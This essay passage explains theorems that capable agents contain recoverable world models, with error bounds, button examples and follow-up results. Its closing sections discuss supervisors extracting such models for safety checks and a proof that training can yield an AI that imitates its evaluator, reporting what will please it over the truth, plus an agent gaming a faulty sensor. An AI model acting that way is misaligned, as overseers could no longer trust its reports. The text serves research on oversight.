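Choices between goals can reveal the transition probabilities. Suppose a button opens a door 70% of the time, and the door then closes by itself. An experimenter who doesn't know the 70% gives the robot an either-or goal. It can raise its left arm, then press the button ten times and have the door open at most k times. Or it can raise its right arm, then press the button ten times and have the door open more than k times. The robot's first movement shows which outcome it is aiming for:

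| k | Chance of at most k openings | Chance of more than k openings | Best first movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | Right arm |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | Right arm |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | Left arm |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | Left arm |

An ideal robot switches arms at k = 7, so the experimenter estimates the chance at 7/10. This matches the true chance only by luck, since the robot would switch at the same point for any true chance between about 0.65 and 0.74. More presses would narrow the range. A robot with a failure rate of 0.1 would still have to switch at 7, but one with a failure rate of 0.5 could switch at 6, 7 or 8.

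Richens and colleagues prove that, for any transition probability P, the error of such an estimate is at most:

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

The first movement adds one sub-goal, and each press adds two, one for reaching and pressing the button and one for the result, so 25 presses give a depth of 51. If P is 0.5 and the failure rate is 0.1, the error is at most about 0.11 at that depth and about 0.03 at a depth of 501. Even an agent with a failure rate of 0.9 would reveal the probability to within 0.1 at a depth of 501.

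The formula allows an agent to not know about rare events. If the button starts a fire once in a thousand presses, the bound at a depth of 501 is about 0.002, twice the probability of a fire. The agent could achieve its goals as reliably as the theorem requires while treating fires as impossible.

Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no "model-free path" to general agents. This holds for agents that meet their standard, if a recoverable model counts as a world model. They also conclude that this removes a key reason for avoiding explicit world models. That is less certain, because training without an explicit model might still be the easier way to get such an agent.

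They also answer the objection that the world is hard to model. Training an agent that generalises to many long tasks must be at least as hard as learning an accurate model, so where nobody can model the world well, nobody can guarantee that an agent will generalise in this way either. An agent there would have to keep learning as it acted.

### A test with 20 states

To test the method, Richens and colleagues generated a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Each action had at most five possible results in any state. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 random steps, with ten agents for each amount of training.

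The experiment used a simpler kind of either-or goal, with a run of successes as one option and a run of failures as the other. With the 70% button, three openings in a row have a probability of 0.343, four in a row 0.240, and a single failure 0.3. An ideal robot would therefore aim for three openings over one failure, but for one failure over four openings. These two choices alone show that the button works between 68% and 72% of the time.

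The table gives the average error of the recovered probabilities:

| Maximum goal depth | 500 training steps | 2,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.077 | 0.034 |
| 100 | 0.156 | 0.074 | 0.032 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.031 |

Every agent failed at least one goal completely, so the theorem gave no guarantee for any of them. The method still worked, because the agents did well on average. Asking about deeper goals stopped helping after a depth of about 100. The remaining error presumably came from the agents themselves, since they had learned from a limited number of steps.

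However, these agents had explicit world models and used them to plan. The recovery method took only their choices as input, so the experiment shows that the method can recover a model that an agent already has. It doesn't show that an agent trained without a model, such as Gato, would acquire one that the method could recover.

### Agents that look one step ahead

An agent that cares only about the immediate result of its next action doesn't need to know any transition probabilities. Suppose a robot has two buttons and must open a door with its next press. It has to know which button is more likely to work, but it would make the same choice whether the buttons worked 90% and 80% of the time or 20% and 10%.

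Richens and colleagues prove that the choices of such an agent, even a perfect one, are not enough to put any limit on a transition probability. This is because all the actions might have the same effects. Every choice would then be equally good whatever the probabilities, so the agent's choices would be compatible with any of them.

The agent that guessed whether a bus would be late also looked only one step ahead, yet its guesses revealed probabilities because the experimenter could compare an unknown chance with a known one by mixing in interventions. The experimenter can't do this in a fixed environment, but can instead use long goals to compare different numbers of successes and failures.

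### New goals and new conditions

While Richens and Everitt recover a causal model, the 2025 theorem recovers only transition probabilities.

Suppose each day's state records whether there are roadworks and whether the bus is late. The agent can choose when to travel and has a table with the chance of each combination for tomorrow. It can use this table to plan for any goal that involves roadworks and late buses. The table shows that the two tend to occur on the same day, but it would look the same whether roadworks delayed buses or late buses led to roadworks. If the council bans roadworks, the agent needs to know which one causes the other.

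From such cases, Richens and colleagues conclude that coping with new conditions requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals. Because the table gives the effects of the agent's own actions, it still contains some causal information, though the researchers leave open exactly how much. A player that wins many games under fixed rules could therefore meet the 2025 standard without having the causal model described in the 2024 theorem.

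### Competence in pieces

The simplest statement of the 2025 theorem requires the same failure rate for every goal up to a given depth, but real agents are good at some things and bad at others. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that a large class of imperfect agents cannot keep to any fixed failure rate as goals get deeper. These agents choose each action from only the current state and the goal.

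If an agent is 1% less likely than the best agent to complete a certain step, and a goal requires that step 230 times, it will achieve the goal only about a tenth as often as the best agent. An argument that assumes the failure rate stays fixed as goals get deeper therefore applies to very few agents.

Lu and colleagues instead test one transition at a time. Success in an online shop may depend on one crucial step, such as logging in, and an agent can do well there while being wrong about pages it never visits. Their tests ask the agent to choose between having a step succeed exactly r times and exactly r + 1 times. If it chooses well enough, the error for that transition is at most:

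1 / (2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δP(1 − P) / (1 − 2δ)

The table compares the two bounds when P is 0.5 and the failure rate is 0.1:

| Goal depth n | Richens and colleagues | Lu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 51 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| 501 | 0.033 | 0.032 |
| 5,001 | 0.011 | 0.031 |

The new bound is much better for short goals but worse for very long ones, though few real agents would still have a failure rate of 0.1 at a depth of 5,001. Richens and colleagues had also partly anticipated the new approach by noting that their proof uses only a small set of goals for each transition.

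The certification algorithm takes the true transition probability as an input and checks whether the agent's choices agree with it. It could therefore help someone find out which parts of a familiar system an agent understands, but it can't reveal an unknown probability. For transitions that fail the test, Lu and colleagues prove that any model built from the agent's behaviour must differ from reality by more than a trivial amount.

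### A questionnaire in the form of goals

The original 2025 proof assumes that the agent never chooses at random and always sees the full state of its environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions, provided the failure rate is below one half. This limit is needed because an agent that chose between the two halves of every either-or goal by tossing a coin could succeed at least half as often as the best agent, yet its choices would reveal nothing about the environment.

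Cifuentes also shows that the simpler goals about runs of successes and failures are enough, and that with these goals the error shrinks faster as the goals get deeper. The goals in the original proof list every order in which the successes could occur, which means more than 33 million orders for 25 presses of a button.

Cifuentes points out a strange consequence of the extension to hidden states. The theorem still applies to an agent that is completely blind, so that every state looks the same to it. After its first movement, the agent can do no better than act at random until the required events have happened, and it may achieve its goal without knowing it. It only has to work out which half of the goal is more likely to come about in this way.

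This makes the theorem look less like a discovery about skilful behaviour. The either-or goals work like a questionnaire, in which the agent uses its first movement to answer whether a probability is above or below some value. An agent that answers every question correctly must have the information. Useful tasks may not require the same answers, since people don't ask a robot to open a door at most seven times out of ten. Richens and colleagues' more realistic maintenance robot must compare its chances of repairing the machine and finding an engineer, but a rough idea of each would usually be enough.

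Cifuentes identifies two changes that would weaken the result. If the goals referred to what the agent observes instead of to hidden states, a blind agent could perform perfectly without knowing anything about the world. The proofs also give the agent unlimited time, so it can wander at random without penalty. The result might not hold if slow agents lost points.

The recovery method is also far from working on large agents. The environment in the 2025 experiment had 20 × 5 × 20, or 2,000, possible transitions, and the method estimates them one at a time. An environment with 30 yes-or-no variables and five actions has about 6 × 10¹⁸. Richens and colleagues leave more scalable algorithms to future work and suggest starting with existing agents that can follow new goals written in the logical language they used. They also note that an agent may know its surroundings well but plan badly. Examining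 its internal activity might then reveal knowledge that a method based on its choices would miss.

### Checking an agent's model for safety

Richens and colleagues hope these methods will help make capable agents safer. Many safety proposals need an accurate model of the agent's environment, for example to check a plan before the agent carries it out. But agents may learn to act in environments that people cannot model. If a capable agent's policy contains an accurate model, its supervisors could extract and use it. The model should also become more accurate as the agent becomes more capable, which is when supervisors would need it most.

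This plan is difficult in practice because the guarantee depends on the agent's failure rate, which supervisors can measure only if they know how well the best possible agent would do. In the button example, that depends on the probability they want to find out. They could estimate it by pressing the button many times themselves, but then they would not need the agent. The bound is also weakest, relative to the probability itself, for rare events, including the rare accidents that safety checks are often meant to detect.

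Richens and colleagues offer an alternative that avoids the first problem. If supervisors assume that the agent acts consistently on its own model, they can use the same method to recover the agent's beliefs, true or false, which would help them predict what it will do. This approach also requires the agent to be pursuing the goal its supervisors gave it.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, including Everitt and Richens, 2026) shows how hard it is to make sure of something like that. It studies a different way to get at an agent's knowledge, which is to train the agent to answer questions honestly, including questions about things its developers can't observe. In one example, developers train an AI system to say whether code is correct, using labels from a human engineer, all of which are right. The system might learn to report whether the code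 is correct, or to report what the engineer would say. Both give the same answers in training, but on code with a fault too subtle for the engineer to notice, only the first gives the right answer.

Friedl and colleagues prove that this problem can arise even with perfect feedback. Suppose the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some in other conditions, and the training method has no preference among agents that perform equally well. Training may then produce an agent that imitates the evaluator instead of an honest one, though the proof doesn't establish how likely this is. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the agent can learn to predict, a perfectly capable agent is certain to imitate the evaluator.

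This does not contradict the 2024 theorem, which, as Friedl and colleagues note, takes the agent's utility as known and fixed. An agent can have an excellent causal model and still use it to predict what will please an evaluator. The same confusion could affect a model extracted from an agent's choices. Suppose the robot learned whether the door had opened from a sensor that now wrongly reports "open" after one in five failed presses. A robot that aims to get an "open" reading would choose as if the button worked 76% of the time, although the door opens only 70% of the time. Supervisors who believed that it was aiming to open the door would put 76% in their model.

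The impossibility result covers training that depends only on what an agent does. Friedl and colleagues suggest that developers could also give feedback based on what they find inside the network.
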